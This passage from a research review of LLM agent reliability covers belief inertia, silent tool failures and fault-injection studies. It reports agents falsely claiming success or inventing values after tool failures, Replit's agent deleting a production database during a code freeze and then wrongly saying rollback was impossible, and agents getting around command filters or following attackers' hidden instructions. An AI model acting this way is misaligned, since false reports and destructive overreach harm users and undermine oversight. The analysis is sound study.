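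Extra general-purpose reasoning did not help DeepSeek V3.2. When Wang and colleagues prompted it to reflect several times before acting, it wrote more than with EVU but succeeded in fewer tasks (46.3% compared with 49.8%). Again, the difference is only a few tasks.

Much of the benefit for small models may come from the shorter prompt. EVU cut the average number of tokens per task from about 1,213 to 893, even though the agent wrote more in each turn. Wang and colleagues also tested MEM1, which summarises the history but doesn't compare expectations with results. In ScienceWorld, MEM1 succeeded in 67.1% of seen and 64.9% of unseen tasks, compared with 70.9% and 70.8% for EVU. These EVU scores match those of the 3-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, which reached 49.7% and 52.8% without EVU. If MEM1 used the same model, summarising alone would account for most of the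 gain.

### A click that changes nothing

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of models on a simpler contradiction, in which the agent acts and the next observation shows the environment unchanged. In one case, an agent at a simulated software company has to tell two colleagues that their passwords are invalid. After writing to Mike Chen, it clicks on Mark Johnson's name, but the page still shows the conversation with Mike. The agent then sends Mike the message meant for Mark, including Mark's password. Unlike many failures that return no error, the failed click is visible on the page.

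To build the company cases, Zhang and colleagues recorded runs of Llama 3.3 70B and found the points where it switched between conversations. They replaced the observation after each switch with a copy of the observation before it. Each tested model then received the frozen history and chose one action.

Another model, o4-mini, judged the replies. It gave 2 points if the agent recognised that its last action had no effect and adapted. It gave 1 if the agent did something suitable, such as trying again, without mentioning the failure, and 0 if it continued as though the action had worked. The table shows the average score on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column can be calculated from the other two if a score of 1 counts as 0.5.

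| Model | Score of 0 | Average score | Recognised the failure explicitly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.1% | 0.385 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 46.2% | 0.526 | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 37.2% | 0.577 | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.4% | 0.397 | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 0.577 | 54% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.2% | 0.532 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.9% | 0.558 | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.0% | 0.539 | 47% |
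| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.5% | 0.686 | 58% |

Larger Qwen models did better, and the newer Claude and Gemini models scored 0 less often than the older ones. But Gemini 2.5 Flash improved only by giving more 1-point replies, and it explicitly recognised the failure less often than Gemini 2.0 Flash. In one 1-point reply, the agent repeated its previous reasoning and command word for word. That action is suitable, but the model may have just copied its last turn. How often a model explicitly recognises the failure is therefore better evidence that it took the observation into account.

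The scores are approximate. On 160 replies from all parts of the benchmark, o4-mini gave the same score as human annotators 75.6% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. Zhang and colleagues also classify some replies as failures even when the agent noticed the problem, for example if it then made up information it should have asked a colleague for. All of these models are now at least a generation old.

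This design fits the idea that an agent's own action leads it to expect a result. After one unsuccessful click, an agent wrote that "we should now be in a chat window with Huang Jie" and typed its message. The history contained no report that the window had opened, so the agent could not have copied this from an earlier observation or mistaken an old report for a new one. It may instead have been following its plan without forming any expectation. Zhang and colleagues' test can't rule this out because it did not measure the belief before the observation.

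### Commands that change their meaning

An agent can also rely on a belief that was true until recently. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 28 tools for a simulated computer system, all with meaningless names such as `fn_32e7`. The agents had to complete five tasks while finding out by trial what each tool did. In one condition, seven of the names swapped functions without notice before each new task. The hardest condition added random timeouts and, for some tasks, a limit of ten actions.

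The researchers counted stale calls, in which an agent used a name for a function it no longer performed.

| Model | Stale calls per task, names exchanged | Stale calls per task, hardest condition | Tasks solved of five, names exchanged | Tasks solved of five, hardest condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.38 | 1.76 | 4.10 | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.33 | 5.32 | 5.00 | 2.85 |
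| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.49 | 1.45 | 1.50 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.75 | 1.62 | 4.90 | 2.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.25 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.93 | 1.26 | 4.90 | 4.05 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 3.67 | 3.37 | 3.15 | 0.75 |

Some newer models do worse than older ones by this count. Gemini 3.1 Pro made more stale calls than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in the hardest condition Claude Sonnet 5 made three times as many as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Toh and colleagues treat the count as a measure of belief inertia, but the count also depends on how long a model keeps trying. Gemini 2.5 Flash made no stale calls when names were exchanged, probably because it rarely got far enough to make them. The newer models also solved many more tasks. Some stale calls are unavoidable, since an agent can discover an exchange only by calling a name that has changed.

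Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash make a fairer comparison, because both almost always used all their actions. In the hardest condition, Claude Sonnet 5 still made about four times as many stale calls as Gemini 3.5 Flash. Some of these may have been sensible retries, since a timeout doesn't show whether a name has changed. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a call immediately after 83.5% of timeouts, compared with 19.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

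A run by Qwen 3.6 27B is a clearer case of a belief that persisted. The agent had been using one command to search files. After an exchange, that command returned empty results, but the agent kept calling it with new search patterns. A real search can also return nothing, so the contradiction was less obvious than a knife on a table. But each function labels its output differently, so the agent could have detected the change by comparing the labels with those from earlier searches.

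The history contains successful uses of the old command, so the model may still expect it to work or may simply be copying the text. These results could fit either explanation. When the researchers gave agents a persistent store of notes, Qwen 3.6 27B's stale calls fell from 3.67 to 2.05 per task, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 2.38 to 2.76. Notes help only if the agent updates them, as the outdated notes in the file-lock experiment also showed.

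Even when an agent notices a change, it may not work out what else must have changed. Suppose `fn_a` used to read files but now lists users, which `fn_b` used to do. If each function has only one name, `fn_b` must have changed too. The seven names exchange functions in a ring, so the agent can find the command that now reads files by calling `fn_b`, then whichever name used to do what `fn_b` does now, and so on. This takes at most six extra calls, provided the agent already knows what every name in the ring used to do.

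Gemini 3.1 Pro made the next call in the ring within three actions in 11.0% of cases, compared with 10.8% for a random choice. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 14.1% of cases, compared with 10.6% for a random choice. The agents didn't know about the ring, so their missing this strategy is unsurprising. But seeing that `fn_b` must have changed requires only the same kind of inference as correcting the backup after reading the report in the three-file example.

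More reasoning helped the agents finish their tasks. With names exchanged, raising reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of runs in which Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all five tasks from 10% to 90%, and Claude Sonnet 5's share from 60% to 100%. But Claude Sonnet 5 followed the ring about as often at low effort (14.0%) as at high effort (14.1%). With more reasoning, it mainly made fewer repeated searches.

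### Old values in long conversations

In the study of agent memory by Fan and colleagues, the model only reads a set of past conversations and answers a question. It takes no actions, so expectations formed by its own actions cannot explain its errors.

State drift means using an outdated or incomplete version of a fact in the prompt. An AI judge gives a failure this label only after ruling out other explanations, such as a badly formatted answer or faulty reasoning from the correct value. On LongMemEval, a DeepSeek model labelled 23 failures as drift and GPT-4o labelled 20, with 16 labelled by both. Their overall agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two people also labelled 12 cases from several benchmarks, half of them chosen because the AI judges had disagreed. One person found one case of drift and the other found three, while the AI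 judge had found six.

The judges agreed even less about why a model had given a wrong answer. When two runs of the same judge also had to name the cause, their agreement was between 0 and 0.09, which is close to chance. The labels therefore can't show whether a model copied an old value or failed to recognise the latest one.

Many of these failures do not involve an outdated value. Only two of the 16 agreed cases came from questions about updated facts, while ten came from questions that combine several conversations. In one of these, a user mentions a small fish tank set up for a friend's child, then a second tank, and later talks at length about a third. When asked for the total, including the child's tank, the model answers two. It left out a tank that the user had mentioned only briefly, rather than relying on a fact that had since been updated.

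Fan and colleagues also tested whether more reasoning would prevent such errors. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash the same 50 questions with its reasoning mode off and on. It answered 42 correctly without reasoning (84%) and 38 with it (76%). Reasoning corrected three wrong answers but introduced seven new errors, including the one about the fish tanks. The difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.34).

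The test is too small to establish their conclusion that drift is not a shortage of reasoning. The model had only eight errors for reasoning to correct, and some of them may not have been drift. By a rough calculation, the true change is between a loss of 20 points and a gain of 4, so a large benefit on these questions is unlikely, but a small one is possible. The result also doesn't conflict with the large gains from written reasoning in the points game, because there the model had to apply a series of updates, while here it mostly had to find and combine scattered facts.

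To study outdated values more directly, Fan and colleagues built StateMemBench, a set of invented conversations in which facts and rules change. Many of the conversations mention a wrong value more often or more prominently than the current one, or leave a calculated figure out of date. Each question is paired with the wrong answer a model would give if the conversation misled it. With the whole conversation in the prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 14.9% of the 322 questions correctly and gave the paired wrong answer to 64.0%. Qwen3.5-9B also answered 14.9% correctly and gave the paired wrong answer to 65.5%. The cases are deliberately difficult, so these rates are weak evidence of how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

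The best evidence that models have trouble identifying the latest value comes from changing the final prompt. The revised prompt asks the model to list each relevant value in chronological order, with turn numbers, and then apply rules such as "later supersedes earlier". A control prompt of the same length asks only for relevant information. On 60 StateMemBench conversations, accuracy was 15 to 32 points higher with the chronological list than with the control, across all six memory and search systems tested and both models. With the memory system Mem0 and Qwen3.5-9B, for example, accuracy was 25.0% with the ordinary prompt, 28.3% with the control and 56.7% with the list.

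The prompt's rules closely match the traps that Fan and colleagues built into the conversations, which gives the prompt an advantage on their benchmark. LongMemEval is a fairer test because other researchers designed it. There, the list raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy by 12 to 25 points over the control, but changed DeepSeek-V4-Flash's by between −5 and +5 points. Poor marking of the latest value is therefore a plausible cause of the smaller model's errors, but it explains less about the stronger model's errors in conversations that weren't written to provoke them.

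## When a failed action returns no warning

Belief inertia can occur only when an agent observes something that contradicts its belief. A silent failure may not produce such an observation. In the three-file example, the first copy command failed and printed nothing.

### How little an "ok" proves

Suppose that 5% of an agent's actions fail, that 90% of the failures still return "ok", and that every successful action returns "ok". By Bayes' rule, the chance that an action failed after returning "ok" is

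$$\Pr(\text{failed} \mid \text{ok}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.90}{0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 1} = \frac{0.045}{0.995} \approx 4.5\%$$

The "ok" lowers the chance that the action failed only from 5% to 4.5%, because failed actions return "ok" almost as often as successful ones.

Reading the state itself gives much stronger evidence, because the result depends on what the action did. Suppose the agent also prints the file after each "ok", and after a failure the contents look right only 1% of the time. If they look right, the chance that the action failed is 0.00045 / 0.95045, or about 0.05%.

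The remaining chances add up over a long run. The table assumes 50 actions that fail independently of each other.

| What the agent receives after each action | Chance that a given action failed | Chance that at least one of 50 failed | Expected failures in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 92% | 2.5 |
| "ok" | 4.5% | 90% | 2.3 |
| "ok", and the contents look right | 0.05% | 2.3% | 0.02 |

An agent that treats every "ok" as proof that its action succeeded would therefore form at least one false belief in nine out of ten runs. A single false belief can lead an agent to destroy data, as in the Gemini CLI file loss.

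The 90% is an assumption, and the true figure depends on the tools. In *RECEIPT*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested commands that prompt for an answer before they act, such as whether to delete a file. The software that runs an agent often closes the command's input, so nobody can answer. Of 156 commands run this way, 81 returned an error and 18 reported success without doing what the user had asked, as when `rm -i` left the files in place. About 18% of the 99 failures were silent. With 18% instead of 90% in the formula, the chance of failure after an "ok" is 0.9%, and the chance of at least one failure in 50 actions is still 38%. The rate may be very different for ordinary commands that don't prompt for an answer.

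Checking the environment after an action can also mislead an agent. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, distinguish a tool's response from its effect. A tool may complete only part of an action and still return a success code, and a check that only confirms an invoice exists would miss a wrong amount on it. Some online databases take time to update all their copies, so a check right after a change may return the old value. The agent could then repeat an action that had worked, such as sending a welcome message. Their software therefore allows a check to return "unknown" and waits before checking again.

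*Done Is Not Correct* (2026) measured the benefit of checking in computer-aided design, where an agent can produce an object that looks valid but has the wrong dimensions. Agents that made a single attempt claimed a faulty design was finished in 22 of 156 runs. When agents had to measure the result first, this happened in 5 of 156 runs. The measurements may also have helped them correct the design, so more accurate beliefs may not explain the whole difference.

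### Breaking a tool on purpose

Silent failures are hard to find in ordinary use, so researchers create them by fault injection. A program intercepts a chosen call from the agent to one of its tools and returns an error or a false result. The researchers then know exactly when the fault occurred and can run the same task without it.

Most of these experiments corrupt the data that a tool returns, for example by leaving out half the rows of a table. The false data may contain a clue, such as a fuel level higher than the tank can hold. When an action such as a copy command fails without any output, the agent gets no clue, so agents would probably detect fewer failures of this kind than these experiments suggest.

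In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models a broken calculator. They wrote 300 problems with three whole numbers and two operations, and put a wrong result in the prompt as the calculator's output. For (2 + 3) × 5, the calculator might return 21, 205 or −25 instead of 25. Models often copied the wrong result and made up a justification for it. Their accuracy was up to 47 percentage points lower than without a calculator.

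The researchers then added a disclaimer that the tool can be wrong and that the model should verify the tool's output. The table gives the share of correct answers when the models reasoned step by step. In a separate test, the models only had to accept or reject an output, without step-by-step reasoning or a disclaimer. Half of those outputs were correct, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Model | Correct answers, no disclaimer | Correct answers, disclaimer | Correct decisions to accept or reject |
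|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 81% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 86% | 89% | 92% |
| Command-R | 29% | 42% | 62% |
| Command-R+ | 60% | 84% | 83% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 93% | 95% | 92% |

The disclaimer helped every model, and it helped GPT-3.5 the most. But arithmetic errors are unusually easy to detect, because a model can work out the answer itself and compare. An agent can't do this for the contents of a file it hasn't read.

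### The effect of an error message

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested whether agents notice a failed call in the middle of a longer task. Six models worked on 24 tasks in 1,920 runs, using simulated environments that included a file system and a travel-booking service. In most runs, one call failed. The call timed out, its tool had disappeared, one of its parameters had been renamed, or it returned a plausible but wrong value. Another model read what the agent wrote next and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

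| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Run ended in the expected state |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Wrong value, no error | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents detected the three faults with an error message almost equally often, even though these faults require different responses. This suggests that agents mainly react to the message itself. The 58.8% detection rate for wrong values overstates how often agents noticed the fault, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the call had worked.

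The expected state is the one that the same model reached in another run without a fault. Two fault-free runs reached the same state only 63.3% of the time, so only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery. The 60.4% recovery rate for wrong values may overstate recovery, because this fault changed what the agent received but not the environment. An agent that gave the user a wrong fuel level could still count as having recovered.

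Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) reduced the task to a single question in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. Each of their 1,024 items asks for a value that only a tool can supply, such as an account balance, and the tool always returns something unusable. The main analysis covers 688 items and one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how often the model stated a value without a warning or gave a false excuse for not answering, such as a permission rule that did not exist.

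| Status returned | Content returned | Unsupported or falsely excused answers |
|---|---|---|
| error | Server error | 0.0% |
| error | Timeout | 0.0% |
| ok | "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% |
| ok | Unreadable characters | 23.3% |
| ok | Outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| ok | Needed field missing | 14.0% |
| ok | Empty result | 8.1% |
| ok | Response cut off before the value | 3.5% |

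The 45.3% is the worst case, and the average over the six kinds of "ok" response is 18.8%. Sethi and colleagues also count an answer as unsupported if it repeats the unusable content, as in "The current balance is #Zx!!". A user would notice something was wrong with such an answer, so these rates don't measure how often the model invented a believable balance.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested agents with real files, databases and shell commands, and compared each final answer with the truth. They planned a fault in each of 2,100 runs, across four models, 30 tasks and nine types of fault. Depending on the model, between 5.5% and 25.9% of these runs ended in a confident answer that was wrong or unsupported. The type of fault with the highest rate, 38.3%, was incomplete or altered data that looked normal. In 84 of the 307 runs with this fault,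 the data was left unchanged, so the rate for data that really was faulty is probably higher.

In this experiment, 15.3% of runs still ended in a false answer after a "permission denied" error, whereas Sethi and colleagues found no false answers after errors. The tasks here take several steps and offer other ways to obtain the data, which may give agents more opportunities to go wrong after the error.

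### Where the false answer starts

In one run, an agent reported total revenue of 32,000 when the correct figure was 48,750. A faulty reading had returned only half the rows, and the agent added them up correctly. Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent accepts bad data when it arrives and bases its answer on that data.

The retry counts suggest that agents give false answers because they silently accept bad data, not because they retry a failing call many times and eventually invent something. In 554 of 609 runs with incomplete or malformed data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in a false answer. Only 55 runs contained more repeats, which is too few for a comparison. Repeating the call would not have exposed these faults, because it returned bad data every time.

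A separate experiment is more convincing because it changed only what the faulty call returned. Agents gave false answers 35.2% of the time when the call returned misleadingly incomplete data, 19.8% when it returned an empty result, and 16.0% when it returned a message that the data was unavailable.

### False beliefs and false reports

The agent that reported 32,000 may have believed it had all the rows. Another agent might know that a tool had failed and state a figure anyway. Both mislead the user, but better checks would help the first agent, while the second already knows about the failure and needs better rules for reporting it. Most of these studies score only the final claim, so they can't fully separate the two cases.

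In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) isolated false reports by giving models 100 prompts that each contained a request and a visible failure, such as a missing attachment. Human evaluators reviewed 3,600 responses from six models. Under ordinary instructions, 22.8% of responses claimed success without support. The rate was 9.3% when the instructions prohibited unsupported claims, and 0.8% when they required separate entries for status, evidence, limitations and next action.

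A model could still overlook a failure in its prompt, but given the results, this is unlikely to explain most of the false claims. Three of the models almost never made false claims when requests were neutral, but made them in 85.0% of responses when the user demanded a choice between options. These models could evidently recognise a failure and still claim success when the user pressed for an answer. The prompts with and without pressure involved different tasks, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

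The experiment by Kaynar and colleagues partly separates false answers caused by false beliefs from those with other causes. An agent that has just learned that the data is unavailable has no reason to believe it has all the data, so the 16.0% rate of false answers in that condition needs another explanation. The rate was 19 points higher when the data was misleading, and false beliefs probably account for most of that increase. The balance between these causes differs between models. DeepSeek-V4 gave false answers in 25% of runs with misleading data and in none when the data was unavailable. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 37% and 33%, so most of its false answers probably had other causes.

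An instruction never to invent values lowered the rate of false answers after permission errors from 15% to 6%, but not after incomplete data (38% without the instruction and 40% with it). An agent that treats its data as complete has no reason to apply the instruction.

Sethi and colleagues reduced unsupported and falsely excused answers from 14.1% to 0.87% by making the model write "OK" or "FAILED" before its answer. The model could therefore recognise nearly all the failures when it had to classify them. This doesn't show that it had recognised them in the original runs, because having to write the label may have prompted the check. The tool also failed in every item, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have classified every item correctly.

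Better information can reduce an agent's false claims without any change to the model. Yang and colleagues found that false claims of success fell from 34 to 9 across five models when the software told agents what a command was waiting for. But the information also let agents answer the command's question and complete the action, so some of the drop may have come from agents succeeding where they would otherwise have falsely claimed success.

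### Stronger models and written reasoning

Stronger models don't reliably notice silent faults unless prompted to look. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 400 tasks in ToolMaze, a collection of simulated tools. Some faults return an error message, while others return well-formed but wrong data, such as a negative stock count. The table gives the percentage of tasks that selected models completed when one tool returned wrong data on its first call only. The warning said that tools might fail and described how to recover.

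| Model | No fault | Wrong data, no warning | Wrong data, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 41.50 | 6.25 | 7.50 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.50 | 9.50 | 9.25 |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.75 | 8.00 | 14.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.00 | 5.75 | 27.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.25 | 6.75 | 43.25 |

Without the warning, the models that did best on ordinary tasks had no advantage when the data was wrong. With it, Claude and Gemini improved greatly, but the two models that scored lowest on ordinary tasks hardly changed. Some stronger models can evidently detect many of these faults but don't usually check for them. Even with the warning, the nine models recovered from only about 28% of temporary faults that gave no error message, compared with 81.4% of those that gave one.

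*When Tools Fail* also reports that recovery improves 3.66 times more slowly with model size than ordinary task success. A tenfold increase in parameters came with a gain of 4.9 percentage points in recovery and 17.9 in task success. The comparison covers only six open-weight models from several developers and combines faults with and without error messages, so it is weak evidence about how model size affects the detection of silent failures.

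A general instruction to check results may not be enough. Kraishan asked two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check whether each result was what they expected, and their detection rate for wrong values stayed at about 60%. The disclaimer in the calculator experiment and the warning in ToolMaze stated that tools can fail, which may explain why they worked better.

Kraishan also compared three reasoning models with similar ordinary models from the same developers. Each cell gives the ordinary model's figure first, then the reasoning model's, over all four kinds of fault.

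| Family | Treated the result as a problem | Changed the next action | Ended in the expected state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.2% / 82.0% | 70.8% / 75.2% | 68.3% / 66.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 82.5% / 78.6% | 65.9% / 74.6% | 42.1% / 38.9% |
| Qwen3 | 84.0% / 67.5% | 74.8% / 92.6% | 46.6% / 44.2% |

Overall, the reasoning models reported a problem 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often, with no clear difference in recovery. Kraishan concludes that they notice fewer problems but act more often. But the study counted an agent as having missed a fault if it noticed the fault without mentioning it. A reasoning model might identify the fault in its private reasoning and then try something else without mentioning it, which would produce the same pattern unless the judge also read that reasoning.

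Kaynar and colleagues tested the effect of written reasoning more directly by making the same four models act without it. False answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of runs, and from 38% to 52% when the data was incomplete or altered. DeepSeek-V4, the one they describe as a reasoning model, had the lowest overall rate at 5.5%, but still gave false answers in 27.2% of runs with incomplete or altered data. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed nearly as many tasks correctly (62.9%, compared with 67.6% for DeepSeek-V4), but gave false answers in 19.0% of runs. General ability therefore doesn't explain the difference in false answers, but the two models come from different developers, so comparing them can't show that reasoning training explains it.

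Greater ability also doesn't ensure that a model will honestly report a failure it has been shown. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, under ordinary instructions, 6.0% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses falsely claimed success, compared with 25.0% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 34.0% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the instructions required separate entries for status and evidence, the rate was at most 2% for every model.

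## What real file systems and repositories show

Records from ordinary use lack the control of fault-injection experiments, but they show what happens when nobody injects faults. An incident report can prove that a kind of failure occurs in practice, but not how often, because nobody counts the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Traces, which are logs of an agent's commands and the text it received, exist for successful runs too, so researchers can count events across many runs. But researchers still have to infer from them what the agent believed.

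### Moving files to a folder that did not exist

The Gemini CLI file loss of July 2025 shows how one false belief can affect a series of commands. The user, identified in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* as the product manager Anuraag Gupta, was trying out Google's coding agent on Windows. Vanlightly's *Remediation* says he told the agent to rename its working folder and move the files into a new one. The command to create the new folder failed, but the agent treated it as successful. It then moved the files one by one, listed the old folder, saw no files and reported that this stage was complete.

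According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Gupta explained that these commands could destroy data because the Windows `move` command renames a file when the destination doesn't exist. Each file would therefore have taken the name meant for the folder and overwritten the file before it. The table applies this explanation to three files, A, B and C.

| Step | Believed state | Actual state, by Gupta's account |
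|---|---|---|
| (start) | A, B and C in the old folder | A, B and C in the old folder |
| Create the new folder | new folder exists | **no new folder** |
| Move A | A in the new folder | **A renamed to the folder's intended name** |
| Move B | A and B in the new folder | **B has that name, A overwritten** |
| Move C | A, B and C in the new folder | **C has that name, A and B overwritten** |
| List the old folder | move complete | **only C survives** |
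| Search for the files, after Gupta asks to undo the move | files lost | only C survives |

If this is right, the agent could have avoided any loss by checking that the new folder existed before it moved anything. After the first move, it could still have recovered A by renaming it, because the data loss began with the second move.

The agent checked the move by listing the old folder. That folder would be empty whether the files had arrived safely or had overwritten each other, so the listing was no evidence that the move had worked. The agent discovered the problem only when Gupta asked it to reverse the move and, according to Slashdot's summary of a Mashable report, several searches failed.

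Vanlightly had read the transcript, which is good evidence that the agent issued the moves and treated them as successful. The claim that the files were overwritten is less well supported. It is Gupta's reconstruction, and he wrote that he had "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows command line and had used AI to analyse what happened (quoted in a copy of the Hacker News discussion on frontpage). The agent's closing message is no more reliable. In it, the agent described the failure to create the folder as only likely, and the files as sent to an unknown location, not overwritten.

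It is also unclear whether the first command failed silently or returned an error that the agent overlooked. A clearer error message would help only if the command failed silently.

A missing folder can do less damage when it causes an error. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) describes a test in which an agent must create two files in a folder that doesn't exist yet. The task doesn't mention that the folder is missing. An agent that wrongly assumes it exists gets an error message when it tries to write the first file, and can then create the folder. In Gupta's account, the equivalent mistake turned each move into a successful renaming, so the agent got no error message.

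### The deleted database

A few days before Gupta's post, Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live production database, even though he had told it not to change anything during a code freeze. Vanlightly recounts that the agent then told Lemkin it was impossible to roll the database back to an earlier version. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and recovered his data.

It is harder to show that a false belief caused this deletion. An agent can break a rule while knowing exactly what the database contains and what its command will do. The agent made the false statement about the rollback after the deletion, so that statement cannot explain the deletion. The agent may have believed that a rollback was impossible, or it may have produced a plausible answer without checking. As in the experiments on false reports, a wrong statement to the user isn't enough to tell which.

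The Gemini CLI agent's actions are evidence that it took the folder to exist. It moved file after file there, which makes sense only if the folder exists, and it did so before anyone asked it for an explanation.

### 290 reports of damage and weaknesses

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues gathered 290 public reports of agents misusing file systems between 2024 and 2026. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent run without asking for permission.) The reports cover 13 agent programs, with 97 about Claude Code, 61 about Codex and 32 about Gemini. Most came from GitHub, where developers share code and report bugs. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the agent correctly carried out a destructive request.

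Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed damage, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness that had not been shown to cause harm. The researchers analysed and labelled 100 reports by hand to define their categories. An agent then cross-checked those labels and proposed labels for the rest, which the researchers reviewed.

The table gives the causes they identified. One report can have several causes, so the numbers add up to more than 290.

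| Where the cause lay | Cause | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pursued the wrong objective | 76 |
| | Extended the task too far | 50 |
| | Ignored an instruction it had | 38 |
| | Lost an instruction from its context | 28 |
| | Used a wrong command or path | 27 |
| | Followed an attacker's hidden instructions | 21 |
| Agent software | Permission rules missing or badly set | 130 |
| | Permission rules did not cover shell commands | 77 |
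| | Agent got around a command filter | 52 |
| | Sandbox (an isolated environment) absent or disabled | 41 |
| | No record of changes, or no way to undo them | 22 |
| User | Approved actions automatically | 80 |
| | Approved a request that did not show its effect | 31 |

None of these categories corresponds to a false belief about the state of the files. The 27 wrong commands or paths come closest, since they include commands that did not do what the model expected. An agent that deletes failing tests instead of fixing the code has the wrong objective, but may have an accurate picture of the files. The categories show that much of the damage has causes other than belief drift, such as missing permission rules, but not what share belief drift causes.

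Zhong and colleagues also recorded how agents reacted to the damage. In the 152 reports where the reaction was known, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, 21% recognised the damage and apologised, and 11% gave a false account of what had happened. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" just after deleting a file.

The 68% figure shows that in many reported incidents, the agent gave no visible sign of having noticed its mistake. It does not mean that agents overlook two-thirds of their mistakes. Users have little reason to report a mistake that the agent noticed and reversed, so the collection probably leaves out many of these. An agent that carried on may also have noticed the damage without mentioning it.

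One of the reports closely resembles the three-file example. Apple's iCloud storage can keep a document online and leave only an empty placeholder on the computer. An agent copied these zero-byte placeholders and then deleted the originals, destroying 110 legal documents. The agent presumably took the copies to be complete. A listing of the copied files would have shown the error only if it included their sizes.

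Such losses are often permanent. Of the 180 reports where the outcome was known, users could not fully reverse the damage in 40%.

Zhong and colleagues argue that agents receive too little information about the effects of their commands. Running `make` to build a program, for example, can start a chain of scripts, one of which may damage a file without the agent or user seeing it. Their file system, YoloFS, holds all changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them, and lets the agent return to earlier versions. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes appeared to fit the task.

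This is a small test by the system's designers, and it changed two things at once by giving agents more information and a way to undo changes. Still, it shows that agents can often recognise damage when the environment makes it visible.

### How much state a real task involves

Agents in controlled experiments often have very little to track. Mouseli and Moayedi's file system contained four files, and the boxes task has seven boxes. *Dude, Where's My State?* (Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much state agents use in more realistic tasks, including those in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult command-line tasks.

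They extracted the files that each shell command read or wrote, and treated each change to a file as a new version. At every point in a run, they counted the existing file versions that a later command would use, then took the highest count in the run. They could analyse 166 of 178 runs, since the other 12 had fewer than three turns with tool use. They also examined 318 runs from τ-Bench, which simulates customer service, counting database entries such as orders and users instead of files.

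| Task | Runs | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 166 | 22.5 files | 131 files | 455 files |
| τ-Bench, retail | 226 | 4 entries | not given | 8 entries |
| τ-Bench, airline | 92 | 2 entries | not given | 3 entries |

The median Terminal-Bench run depended on more than five times as many files as Mouseli and Moayedi's whole file system contained. The files in the median run would take up about 11,500 tokens, and those in a run at the 90th percentile about 64,500. The 99th-percentile figure is less reliable, since only one or two of the 166 runs lie above it.

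An agent may not need an accurate belief about every file in this count. It can reread a file before using it, and a script may process a hundred data files when the agent needs to know only their folder. Mehrotra and colleagues also note that their method of finding file names is approximate, and that the counts describe what agents used, not what every correct solution requires. A log that reconstructs files from commands could also repeat the agent's mistaken belief. In the three-file example, it could record the first copy as a new version of `report.txt` even though the command had failed.

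### What a trace leaves out

Traces can show that an agent never received some information. In runs of OpenHands, an open coding agent, the software shortened long outputs and marked the cuts. It cut at least one view of a file in 20,839 of 67,074 runs. Mehrotra and colleagues looked for cases where the missing part included a line that the reference solution changed. They then compared 2,405 runs in which the agent saw that line before editing the file with 1,187 in which it did not.

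The agents that eventually saw the line solved 48.5% of their tasks, compared with 35.8% for the others. But the difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for which tasks the agents were attempting (odds ratio 0.89, 95% interval 0.67 to 1.19), so the raw difference doesn't show that missing the line lowered the success rate. An agent may also solve a task without that line.

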